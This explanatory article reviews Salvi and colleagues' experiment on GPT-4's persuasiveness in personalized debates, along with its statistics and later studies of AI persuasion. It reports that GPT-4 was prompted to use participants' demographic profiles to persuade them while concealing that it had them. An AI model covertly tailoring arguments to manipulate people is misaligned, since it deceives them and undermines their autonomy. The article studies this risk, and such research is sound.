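# The Salvi et al. experiment on GPT-4's persuasiveness in personalized debates

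## How the debates were run

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could change people's opinions in a short written debate more effectively than a human opponent, and whether giving it a few demographic facts about the person would help. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds (the chance of an outcome divided by the chance of its absence) that people agreed more with their opponent's side after the debate were about 82% higher than when they debated a human. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no statistically reliable advantage over human opponents.

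Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West worked at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, and their co-author Riccardo Gallotti worked at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, Italy. They posted their working paper in March 2024, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the journal version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in May 2025. They preregistered the experiment, filing a public, dated record of its design before collecting the data. A study with four groups of debates and thirty topics allows many possible comparisons, and preregistration makes it harder for researchers to pick out a favorable one afterwards.

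### Microtargeting and cheap text

Microtargeting means tailoring a political message to its recipient, usually by demographic or political traits. A campaign for higher taxes on the rich might write to a retired Republican about the national debt and to a student Democrat about tuition fees. The idea is older than language models, but for a long time its cost limited its use. According to Salvi and colleagues, a campaign had to find out who its targets were and then produce different messages for them.

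Language models can write a thousand versions of an argument as easily as one. They may also make it easier to learn about the people those arguments are meant to persuade. The working paper cites research in which language models and other AI systems inferred personal traits from Facebook likes, Reddit posts and credit card spending. In *AI’s new power of persuasion*, EPFL's account of the study, West described a language model connected to people's Facebook likes as "Cambridge Analytica on steroids", after the political consultancy that became notorious in 2018 for using Facebook data to profile American voters. The experiment used no Facebook data, only six answers that participants gave about themselves.

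By early 2024, researchers had fair evidence that language models could write persuasively. Most of it concerned GPT-3, the predecessor of GPT-4, and most of it concerned single messages. In the studies that Salvi and colleagues review, Bai and colleagues found GPT-3's messages on policy issues about as persuasive as those written by humans, and Palmer and Spirling got a similar result on partisan American issues. Goldstein and colleagues found GPT-3's news articles nearly as persuasive as the work of professional propagandists, and Karinshak and colleagues found that readers preferred its pro-vaccination messages to human ones. It was less clear whether tailoring messages to the reader made them more persuasive, because the few experiments on that question had conflicting results.

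Persuasion in conversation had received less attention. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) noted a year later that much of the research still dealt with static, one-shot messages. Unlike the writer of a leaflet, a persuader in a debate has to answer objections from someone who is also building their own case, so success with leaflets does not guarantee success in debate. The best-known attempt at a debating machine, which Slonim and colleagues presented in 2021, had performed respectably but fallen short of expert human debaters. In an interview with Dolan (2025) for the psychology news site PsyPost, *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, Salvi said he had wanted to learn whether a model could persuade people at all and how far personalization might amplify its influence.

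### From sign-up to debriefing

Participants joined through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in experiments. Recruitment ran from December 2023 to February 2024 and was open to adults living in the United States. Participants received £2.50 for a session that took a median of 16 minutes, or roughly £9.40 an hour. Each person could debate only once, so that nobody had more practice than anyone else.

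The researchers told participants not to use ChatGPT or similar tools. If a human opponent had pasted in text from a chatbot, the debate would no longer have been between two people. The team manually checked every debate and discarded those with clear signs of AI use or plagiarism.

The participant began with a short survey that asked for six things:

- gender
- age
- ethnicity
- level of education
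- employment status
- political affiliation

Participants filled in the survey at their own pace and then waited for an opponent. The debates ran on Empirica, a platform for live experiments with multiple participants. Every five minutes, the platform randomly assigned each waiting participant to one of the four conditions and matched them with a person or GPT-4 accordingly. It then randomly selected a proposition for each pair and assigned one side to argue for it (PRO) and the other against it (CON), also at random.

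The researchers assigned topics and sides at random, regardless of what participants believed, so someone who thought the death penalty barbaric might have to defend it. Salvi and colleagues regard this as essential to the design. If participants had chosen their own topics or sides, a difference between the conditions might have come from those choices rather than from the opponent.

The timed part began with a one-minute screening stage, in which participants saw the proposition but did not yet know which side they would have to argue. They rated their agreement with it on a scale from 1 to 5 and reported how much they had thought about it before. Asking before they knew their side kept the assigned role from influencing the first rating.

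The debate proper lasted ten minutes and took place entirely in writing. Its format was a simplified version of the one common in competitive academic debating:

- **Opening (4 minutes).** The participant set out the main arguments for the assigned side, before reading anything the opponent had written.
- **Rebuttal (3 minutes).** The participant responded to the opponent's opening.
- **Conclusion (3 minutes).** The participant either answered the opponent's rebuttal or restated their own case.

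Participants then took an exit survey, again without a time limit. They gave the same agreement rating as before, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the two ratings. Participants also said whether they thought their opponent had been a human or an AI. The researchers told them which it was only after they had answered.

### Choosing the topics

The researchers wanted a broad set of propositions because a single topic could easily have produced a misleading result. A model might, for example, have excellent arguments about school uniforms and poor ones about Ukraine. The researchers began with 60 candidates from three sources: ProCon.org, a website that lists arguments on public controversies; a collection of online debates compiled by other researchers; and the practice topics of the National Speech & Debate Association, an American organization for competitive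 debaters.

A candidate topic had to be easy to understand and broad enough for people to pick the aspect that interested them. It also had to divide opinion, and an ordinary person had to be able to think of reasons on both sides within a few minutes. These rules excluded some important questions, such as the future of the Senate filibuster, which was too technical, and whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, which takes data and research to debate properly. People could argue about the remaining questions from values and general knowledge. Such questions suit a ten-minute exchange between strangers but leave out disputes that depend on detailed evidence.

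In November 2023 the team had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rate the 60 candidate topics. The team planned for twenty American workers to score each topic from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed with the proposition, how much they knew about it, and how easy it would be to debate. To catch workers who were clicking at random, the researchers also asked whether people should work twenty months per year, and they threw out the answers of anyone who didn't disagree.

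They then calculated two numbers for each topic from the agreement ratings. Unanimousness is the gap between the number of raters who agreed and the number who disagreed. Strength is the average distance of the ratings from the neutral score of 3:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |3 - A_{it}|$$

Here $A_{it}$ is the agreement score that rater $i$ gave to topic $t$, and $N$ is the number of raters. If ten raters answer 2 and ten answer 4, opinion is evenly split, so unanimousness is 0, but nobody feels strongly, so strength is only 1. If the same raters had answered 1 and 5 instead, unanimousness would still be 0 and strength would be 2, the maximum.

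The researchers removed the ten topics that people agreed on too much to debate. From the remaining 50, they removed the 20 that raters found hardest to debate. They sorted the last 30 by strength into three groups of ten. "Should the Penny Stay in Circulation?" was in the low-strength group, the use of animals in scientific research in the medium-strength group, and the use of race as a factor in college admissions in the high-strength group.

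Other topics seem misplaced. Abortion is in the low-strength group, along with the death penalty and voting rights for felons, while school uniforms and the importance of arts education are in the high-strength group. Few Americans would say people feel more strongly about school uniforms than abortion. The formula and the small number of raters explain these placements. Nearly all the raters chose 2, 3 or 4 on abortion, so their average distance from neutral was low.

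The debaters were a later, different sample, and Salvi and colleagues found that the three topic-strength groups correlated very poorly with the strength of opinion the debaters reported. The labels are therefore a weak guide to how firmly any given debater held a view. This matters most for the journal version, which treats topic strength as a third factor in the design and so has 12 conditions instead of the working paper's four.

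### The instructions to GPT-4

The debates used gpt-4-0613, a fixed version of GPT-4, with short instructions. The opening prompt asked the model to pretend it was in an online debate, gave it the proposition and its side, and asked for an argument of one or two sentences. It also told the model to skip greetings such as "Ladies and gentlemen", as there was no audience, and not to address the opponent directly unless the opponent did so first.

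For the rebuttal, GPT-4 received the participant's opening and was told to address its main points. For the conclusion, it received the participant's rebuttal and could answer it, add new arguments or repeat old ones. GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences each time. Human players had only a time limit, and they wrote longer texts than GPT-4 did.

When personalization was on, the prompt for the opening also included the participant's six survey answers, with "(important!)" next to political orientation. It instructed GPT-4 to use this information astutely to craft arguments "more likely to persuade and convince your opponent". It also instructed GPT-4 not to mention any of these characteristics or reveal that it had them, so participants had no direct sign that the arguments were tailored to them.

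The prompt contained no theory of persuasion and no advice on which arguments suit which people. As an example of how GPT-4 adapted its arguments, Salvi told Dolan about the debates on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to every citizen. GPT-4 presented the policy to Republicans as a source of economic growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality.

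### The four conditions

Each participant debated either a human or an AI, and the opponent either had the participant's profile or did not, which made four conditions. The numbers below come from the working paper.

| Condition | Opponent | Opponent sees the profile? | Debates | People taking part | People whose opinions entered the main analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-Human | Another participant | No | 150 | 300 | 300 |
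| Human-AI | GPT-4 | No | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Human-Human, personalized | Another participant | Yes | 110 | 220 | 110 |
| Human-AI, personalized | GPT-4 | Yes | 150 | 150 | 150 |

A full condition had five debates on each of the 30 topics. The personalized Human-Human condition was still 40 debates short when the working paper came out, which is why that version has 820 participants and the journal version has 900.

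In the Human-Human, personalized condition, only one of the two players saw the other's answers to the six survey items that GPT-4 also received, without a name attached. That player had to read the answers, decide how to use them and write an argument within the ordinary time limits. From these debates, Salvi and colleagues used only the other player's opinions in their main analysis, because that player was in the same position as a participant facing GPT-4 with a profile. In the Human-Human condition, neither player had information about the other, so both could count as targets of persuasion, and each debate supplied two results.

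The Human-Human condition is the baseline for the study's main comparisons. Its participants were Prolific users arguing for randomly assigned sides, so the experiment compares GPT-4 with untrained members of the public and does not show how GPT-4 would compare with skilled persuaders.

GPT-4 is also an old model. In *Deprecations*, its list of models due for retirement, OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613, and by November it was directing users of considerably later models to the GPT-6 series. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since tested newer systems against much tougher opponents. They found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the systems were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

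## What was measured and what was found

Salvi and colleagues converted participants' agreement ratings into opponent-aligned agreement, a score from 1 to 5 on which a higher number always means closer to the opponent's side. They subtracted the ratings of participants arguing for the proposition (PRO) from 6 and left the ratings of those arguing against it (CON) unchanged. Without this adjustment, a rise in agreement over the course of a debate would mean a move towards the opponent's side for CON participants but away from it for PRO participants.

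Suppose a participant has to argue that the penny should stay in circulation. She rates her agreement 4 before the debate and 3 afterwards. Her flipped scores are 2 and 3, so she has moved one point towards her opponent's position. If she had given the same ratings while arguing the CON side, her scores would have stayed at 4 and 3, a move of one point away from her opponent's position. She would also have begun the debate agreeing with her opponent, which was quite common because sides were assigned at random.

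### The statistical model

The five answers have an order but no fixed distances between them, so moving from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may take more or less persuasion than moving from "disagree" to "neutral". The simplest analysis, averaging the change in score in each condition, would treat the answers as ordinary numbers. *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables* summarizes Liddell and Kruschke's warning that this can distort effect sizes, produce false positives and even reverse the order of two groups.

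Salvi and colleagues instead used a partial proportional odds model. Models of this family assume that each person has an opinion somewhere on a continuous hidden scale, and that thresholds divide the scale into the five available answers. The model then looks at four cut-offs: finishing above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4. For each cut-off $a$, it describes the odds that a participant finishes above $a$ rather than at or below it:

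$$\log \frac{P(Y_{\text{after}} > a)}{P(Y_{\text{after}} \le a)} = \beta_T T + \beta_X X - \alpha_a - \gamma_a Y_{\text{before}}$$

$Y_{\text{before}}$ and $Y_{\text{after}}$ are opponent-aligned agreement before and after the debate. For each cut-off, $\alpha_a$ sets the baseline and $\gamma_a$ is the weight of the starting score. $T$ is the participant's condition, with Human-Human as the reference, and $X$ contains optional variables such as age or education. A positive $\beta_T$ means higher odds of finishing above the cut-off than in Human-Human debates, and $e^{\beta_T}$ is the ratio between the two odds.

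The model is "proportional" because each condition has a single $\beta_T$ for all four cut-offs. If an opponent multiplies the odds of finishing above 2 by 1.5, it must also multiply the odds of finishing above 4 by 1.5. The model is only "partial" because the starting score gets a separate coefficient at each cut-off. The researchers checked this choice with a Brant-Wald test, which clearly rejected using one coefficient across all cut-offs for the starting score but not for the conditions.

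The assumption matters because a single odds ratio can hide a mixed result. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials* points out that a treatment that helps at some levels of a scale and harms at others can average out to no effect. The test gave little sign of this problem in the Human-AI, personalized condition (p = 0.32). It came close to rejecting the assumption in the Human-Human, personalized condition (p = 0.06), so that condition's odds ratio is a less reliable summary.

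### Results against human opponents

The table compares each condition with Human-Human. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect.

| Condition | Change in odds of a higher final score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-AI, personalized | +81.7% | +26.3% to +161.4% | below 0.01 |
| Human-AI | +21.3% | −16.7% to +76.6% | 0.31 |
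| Human-Human, personalized | −17.4% | −46.1% to +26.5% | 0.38 |
| Human-AI, personalized (journal version) | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-4 with the profile had a statistically reliable advantage. The interval for GPT-4 without the profile runs from a moderate disadvantage to an advantage of nearly 77%, so the experiment had too few participants to tell whether this version was equal to human opponents. People who received a profile did slightly worse than people without one, but chance could easily account for the difference, and there were again too few participants to tell whether the profile mattered.

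The journal version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reports the same experiment with 80 more participants, who debated each other in the 40 late debates in the Human-Human, personalized condition. Both versions therefore use the same debates to compare personalized GPT-4 with ordinary human opponents, which is why the estimate barely changed.

In the raw scores, opponent-aligned agreement fell by an average of 0.22 points on a five-point scale in Human-Human debates, so participants typically ended slightly further from their opponent's side than they began. The average also fell in Human-AI and in Human-Human, personalized. It rose only in Human-AI, personalized, by 0.14 points. The gap between that condition and Human-Human is therefore 0.36 points, and more than half of it comes from the fall in Human-Human.

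The rise of 0.14 is also uncertain on its own. Individual changes in that condition had a standard deviation of 1.18, which for 150 people implies a standard error of about 0.10, so the data are consistent with a true average change of zero. There is good evidence that people who debated personalized GPT-4 ended up closer to their opponent's side than people who debated a human did, but much weaker evidence that personalized GPT-4 moved the average participant towards its side at all. Why scores fell in the other conditions is a separate question, but the answer affects how to explain GPT-4's advantage.

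### What 81% higher odds means

West told EPFL that the team was "very surprised by the 82% number". The number may be surprising partly because it is a change in odds. Odds are less familiar than probabilities, and a change usually sounds larger when expressed in odds.

A participant with a 30% chance of finishing above some score after debating a human would have odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying those odds by the journal's odds ratio of 1.812 gives about 0.78, which converts back to a probability of 0.78 / 1.78, or about 44%. Multiplying the probability itself by 1.812, which gives 54%, would be wrong, as would adding 81 percentage points, which gives an impossible 111%.

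The working paper's coefficients imply that, averaged over the five possible starting scores, a participant in a Human-Human debate had roughly a 25% chance of finishing at 4 or 5, on the opponent's side of neutral. The chance was roughly 38% against GPT-4 when it had the participant's profile.

These chances describe where people end up, given where they started, not whether they change their minds. Someone who starts and stays at 3 counts in GPT-4's favor if similar people who debated humans dropped to 2.

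Salvi and colleagues separately examined whether people changed their score at all, in either direction. The odds of any change were about 52% higher in the Human-AI, personalized condition than in the Human-Human condition (p = 0.04). People who started with a moderate opinion changed more often than those who started neutral, while people with strong opinions changed about as often as neutral people. Scores also changed less on topics that the earlier panel of raters had said they knew more about.

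### The 64.4% figure

The journal abstract includes a number that the working paper did not have. Leaving aside the pairs in which the two did equally well, personalized GPT-4 persuaded better than the human opponent in 64.4% of cases. This appears to be the odds ratio in another form, since

$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 0.644$$

*Odds ratios deconstructed* (Hoppe, Hoppe and Walter, 2017) explains why the conversion works for an outcome with two possible values. Suppose every person in the treatment group is paired with every person in the control group. Among the pairs whose outcomes differ, the odds ratio is the number in which only the treated person had the outcome, divided by the number in which only the control person did.

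In the example above, 30% of people finish above a certain score after debating a human and about 44% after debating personalized GPT-4. In 1,000 random pairs with one person from each group, only the person who debated GPT-4 would finish above the score in about 306 pairs, and only the person who debated a human would in about 169. In the other 525, both or neither would. The person who debated GPT-4 is therefore the one above the score in 64.4% of the 475 pairs where the two people differ, but is the only one above it in just 31% of all pairs.

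Ties are less common on the full five-point scale than with a single cut-off, but they still matter. Harrell (2022), in *Equivalence of Wilcoxon Statistic and Proportional Odds Model*, gives a formula for the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other, counting ties as half. With $r$ for the odds ratio, it is

$$\frac{r(r - \log r - 1)}{(r - 1)^2}$$

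An odds ratio of 1.812 corresponds to about 60%, where 50% would mean no difference. Salvi told Dolan that GPT-4 had been more persuasive than real people "about 64% of the time", a figure that leaves out ties. He also called the margin "a landslide", which overstates a clear lead of 60 to 40.

The 64.4% figure compares different people, since each participant debated only once and nobody faced both a human and GPT-4. It therefore does not mean that 64% of people would find GPT-4 more persuasive than a human. *Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical treatment that greatly helps the patients who would otherwise do worst and slightly harms everyone else. A random treated patient does better than a random untreated one 65% of the time, but only 31% of patients are better off with the treatment. Nothing suggests that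 GPT-4's effect was this uneven, but the 64.4% figure does not rule it out.

Press coverage introduced a plainer error by treating a share of comparisons as a measure of how much more persuasive GPT-4 was. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* carries a press release from Springer Nature, the journal's publisher, which first describes language models as more persuasive than humans "64% of the time" but later describes GPT-4 as "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents". Gizmodo's *AI Can Beat You in a Debate* repeated the later version. On the raw scores, "64.4% more" would not make sense, because human opponents on average moved people in the wrong direction. Gallotti reported the figure correctly in FBK's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) now more persuasive than humans in debates?* (2025), limiting it to cases with a clear difference in persuasiveness.

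### Differences between people and topics

Republicans had about 60% higher odds than Democrats of finishing closer to their opponent's side (interval +6% to +141%, p = 0.02). This result combines all four conditions, so it does not show that Republicans were especially susceptible to GPT-4. It may also be a fluke, because the analysis estimated 25 demographic differences, and one or two of them would normally fall below p = 0.05 by chance.

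Including the demographic variables lowered the main result only slightly, from about +82% to about +77%, so random assignment had evidently not filled the personalized GPT-4 condition with unusually persuadable people. Salvi and colleagues also wrote that language models outperformed humans "across every topic and demographic", but this regression cannot support that claim because it estimates one effect per condition for all participants and does not test whether the effect differs between groups.

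For the journal version, the researchers compared topics by how strongly people held opinions on them. According to Dolan, personalized GPT-4 was especially effective on topics where opinions were weaker, while its advantage on the high-strength topics was smaller and not statistically significant. It may still have been effective on those topics, because each group of ten topics supplied only a third of the debates, which makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large as for the full sample. Even if the true effect had been +81% in every group, each group would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of reaching significance.

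### The effect of personalization itself

The 81% increase in odds compares GPT-4 with the profile to humans without one, so it reflects both a different opponent and extra information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile isolates the effect of personalization. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.817 / 1.213) gives about 1.50, meaning the profile raised the odds of a higher final score by about 50%. Salvi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for this difference.

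They took this as evidence that GPT-4 with personal information "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without it, but the p-value of 0.04 is a reason for more caution. The odds ratio of 1.50 is 0.40 on the model's logarithmic scale, and that p-value puts the estimate about 2.05 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore about 0.20, which gives a 95% interval of roughly +2% to +120% for the change in the odds. The data are consistent with personal information having almost no effect, and also with it more than doubling the odds.

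A standard error of 0.20 also determines what the experiment could detect. To reach p = 0.05, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 0.39, which corresponds to +48%. The observed +50% only just cleared that bar. The chance that a study produces a significant result is its power. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, give the standard formula, in which $\beta$ is the true effect, $se$ the standard error and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution:

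$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(\frac{|\beta|}{se} - 1.96\right) + 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{|\beta|}{se} + 1.96\right)$$

In a study with low power, the true effect may be smaller than the threshold for significance, in which case only an overestimate can be significant. Van Zwet and Cator proved that significant estimates exaggerate the true effect on average, a problem known as the winner's curse, and that the relative exaggeration grows as power falls. For a standard error of 0.20, their formulas give the following values, with the averages taken on the logarithmic scale and converted back.

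| True effect of the profile on the odds | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates |
|---|---|---|
| +25% | 20% | +65% |
| +48% | 50% | +74% |
| +75% | 80% | +88% |

If the profile really raised the odds by 25%, four out of five experiments like this one would have missed the effect, and the fifth would typically have reported an effect more than twice as large on the logarithmic scale. This comparison would have had the usual target of 80% power only if the true effect was around +75%. The true effect can't be determined from the table, and the observed +50% is smaller than the average significant estimate in every row. Still, +50% is more likely to be too high than too low, unless there were good reasons beforehand to expect a large effect.

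The comparison with humans who had a profile has the same weakness. Salvi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could exploit personal information "much more effectively than humans". This conclusion depends on the gap between the estimated effects of receiving the profile, a gain of about 50% for GPT-4 and a loss of about 17% for humans. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.04 for this gap too. The evidence that personalized GPT-4 had an advantage over humans without a profile is much stronger than the evidence for personalization's part in that advantage.

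## What could explain GPT-4's advantage

The researchers assigned opponents at random, so they can attribute the gap between the conditions to the opponents, apart from chance variation, but they can't tell from this which of GPT-4's qualities mattered. GPT-4 wrote differently from the human debaters, most participants could tell that it was a machine, and the human opponents were amateurs with a few minutes to write. Participants also had to argue a case themselves, which can change a person's opinion whatever the opponent does.

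### Writing style

Salvi and colleagues ran the full text of each debater's arguments through Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and emotions, and scores texts on broader qualities such as analytical thinking. They also used the Flesch score, a standard measure of readability. GPT-4 used significantly more logical and analytical language than people did. People wrote longer texts that were easier to read, and they used "I" and "you" more often. GPT-4's prompts partly explain the differences in length and use of "you".

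A second tool, a classifier that detects social elements of conversation, showed a similar pattern in the opening arguments. GPT-4 drew much more on factual knowledge, while people more often appealed to what they had in common with the reader, expressed support and trust, or joked. Earlier research had linked these elements to changes of opinion in online debates, so the difference could plausibly have affected the results.

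Style may therefore have helped or hurt GPT-4 against human opponents in general, but it is a poor explanation for the gain from personalization, because the measured features hardly differed whether or not GPT-4 had the profile. Salvi told Dolan that the advantage seemed to come from which arguments GPT-4 made, and gave as an example how GPT-4's case for a basic income shifted.

The text analysis is better evidence against style as the explanation than for content. A dictionary of word categories would give much the same scores to an argument that a basic income promotes growth and an argument that it reduces inequality. The analysis therefore can't show how often GPT-4 changed its arguments to suit the reader, or whether the changes worked. The scores would also be similar if the profile had barely affected the arguments, which the weak statistical evidence for personalization doesn't rule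 out. A more direct test would give some participants arguments that GPT-4 had tailored to somebody else. If those worked just as well, tailoring would not explain the gain.

### Arguing for an assigned side

Participants spent four minutes writing in favor of their assigned side before they read anything from their opponent. Having to argue for a position can move people towards it, which is called self-persuasion. Salvi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why average scores moved away from the opponent's side in every condition except Human-AI, personalized. They also cite earlier studies in which people's opinions hardened after they expressed them or met with disagreement.

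The Human-Human debates support this suggestion. The average score in them fell by 0.22 points, so people on balance moved towards the side they had to defend. A general drift of opinion towards the proposition would have left the average unchanged, because each debate had one participant on either side and the drift would have raised one score and lowered the other. "Hardening" is a slightly misleading word, because sides were assigned at random. A participant who disliked school uniforms but came to like them after having to defend them would lower the average just as much as one who already liked them and came to like them more.

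A participant's change of score can be thought of as the opponent's pull, $o$, minus the pull of the participant's own arguments, $s$. The gap of 0.36 points between personalized GPT-4 and ordinary human opponents then has two parts:

$$0.36 = (o_{\text{GPT-4}} - o_{\text{human}}) + (s_{\text{human}} - s_{\text{GPT-4}})$$

If participants talked themselves into their assigned side equally whether they faced GPT-4 or a human, self-persuasion explains none of GPT-4's advantage, and GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents. If they defended their side less against GPT-4, some of its advantage came from participants persuading themselves less. Any such difference would have had to arise in the rebuttal and the conclusion, which took up six of the ten minutes, because participants wrote their openings before seeing anything from their opponent.

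To separate the effects of writing and reading arguments, the researchers would have needed a group that wrote arguments but never read an opponent's. Ideally, another group would have rated the propositions twice without debating. The experiment had neither group, so it is unclear how far the result applies to people who read an argument online without first having to make the opposite case.

### Recognizing the AI

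People might defend their side less because they think they are arguing with a machine. About three in four participants who debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as an AI, while those who debated a human did no better than chance. Participants seem to have judged by style. They more often took a text for human if it was easy to read or used "I" a lot, although the evidence for both was borderline (p = 0.05 and p = 0.07).

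According to Dolan, participants who believed they were debating an AI were more likely to shift their opinions. Dolan suggests that an AI may seem less threatening or less emotionally invested than a person. But participants guessed whether their opponent was an AI after the debate, so those who found the arguments impressive may have concluded that a machine had written them.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that avoid this problem by controlling who participants think they are talking to. Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, and his co-author Jung had participants discuss a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some participants thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person. In both groups, a language model wrote the replies and was instructed to argue for the opposite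 of the participant's view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

In their messages to the AI, participants disagreed openly less often, used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI cannot change its mind, which makes arguing with it seem pointless. When the researchers told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, people argued more and its advantage shrank. The same happened when participants had an explicit goal of persuading their partner. The AI also lost its relative advantage when participants received a message that they could not answer.

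These experiments show that the belief can matter, but it had less chance to affect the debates with GPT-4. Participants were assigned a side and had to argue for it through three stages. That is closer to the situation in which Tomaino's effect shrank than to a casual chat about exercise. They also had to work out whether their opponent was a human or an AI. People don't need to recognize an AI to be persuaded by it. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers research in which such conversations weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognized the AI.

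Recognition also does little to explain the gain in persuasiveness from the profile, since participants could spot GPT-4 with or without it. Salvi and colleagues modeled who would guess "AI", accounting for features of the text. Relative to Human-Human, the coefficients were 0.61 for Human-AI and 0.46 for Human-AI, personalized, so participants were, if anything, slightly less inclined to suspect the more persuasive version.

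### The human opponents

Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's human rivals may have argued badly when assigned positions they did not believe in. To check, they reran their model on the Human-Human debates alone and added each opponent's pre-debate opinion. If insincerity had weakened the arguments, opponents who believed in their side should have been more persuasive. The estimated effect was in the opposite direction and was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

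This is mild evidence that insincerity was not the problem. The check covers only 150 debates, so it could have missed a moderate effect, and it concerns only conviction, not skill, effort or time. The researchers accept that the time limits may have held people back, especially those who also had a profile to read, so the disappointing results in Human-Human, personalized shouldn't be treated as proof that people can't tailor an argument.

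The June 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer AI systems with experts. In four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations, human persuaders and AI systems tried to influence 6,923 people. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The effects below are the differences in average opinion, in percentage points, between people who talked with a persuader and people who did not.

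| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research on topics they had chosen | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

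The tournament had started with 1,154 people, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in the three more skilled groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

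The control group also helps with the puzzle about self-persuasion. The people in these conversations did not have to defend an assigned side, and even untrained persuaders moved them in the intended direction. So the debate format probably contributed to the negative averages in the GPT-4 experiment, and ordinary people are better at persuasion than those averages might suggest.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practice against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims, but their improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

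The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed. Without those limits, the AI had averaged 294 words a message and begun to reply in less than a second, while elite debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds to write them. With the limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to +1.6).

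Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it could deliver. Restricting the length and speed of its messages cut the average number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12, and across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims were more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute had also found that fact-dense conversations persuade more. The evidence that length and speed together matter is strong because the researchers varied them experimentally, but the evidence for the number of claims is weaker because it rests on a correlation between group averages. The chat platform may also have exaggerated the AI's speed advantage, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply.

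Writing more or faster cannot explain GPT-4's success in the earlier debates, because it wrote less than its human opponents and the fixed stages kept it from using its speed to send more messages. By contrast, UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes conversations in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader.

GPT-4 might still have packed more information into each sentence. Its greater use of factual knowledge fits that idea, but Salvi and colleagues did not count checkable claims. Indirect evidence also suggests that an AI can do well with short messages. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the slowed-down AI was 4.2 points behind the unrestricted one, whereas random members of the public were 8.2 points behind. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the slowed-down AI would have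 beaten ordinary people by about 4 points. However, that AI was newer and more capable than GPT-4, and it had no personal profile to work from.

Weak opposition is therefore a fair criticism of the original comparison, though later systems have also won against stronger opposition. Like recognition, weak opposition would have favored GPT-4 with or without the profile, so it cannot explain the difference that personalization seemed to make.

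### Outside the laboratory

Salvi and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after the debate, so their experiment doesn't show how long the changes lasted. Later results suggest that most of the effect may have faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the political experiments rated the same proposals five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points.

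In the same researchers' fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised donations by 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers did. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the conversations with the AI nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

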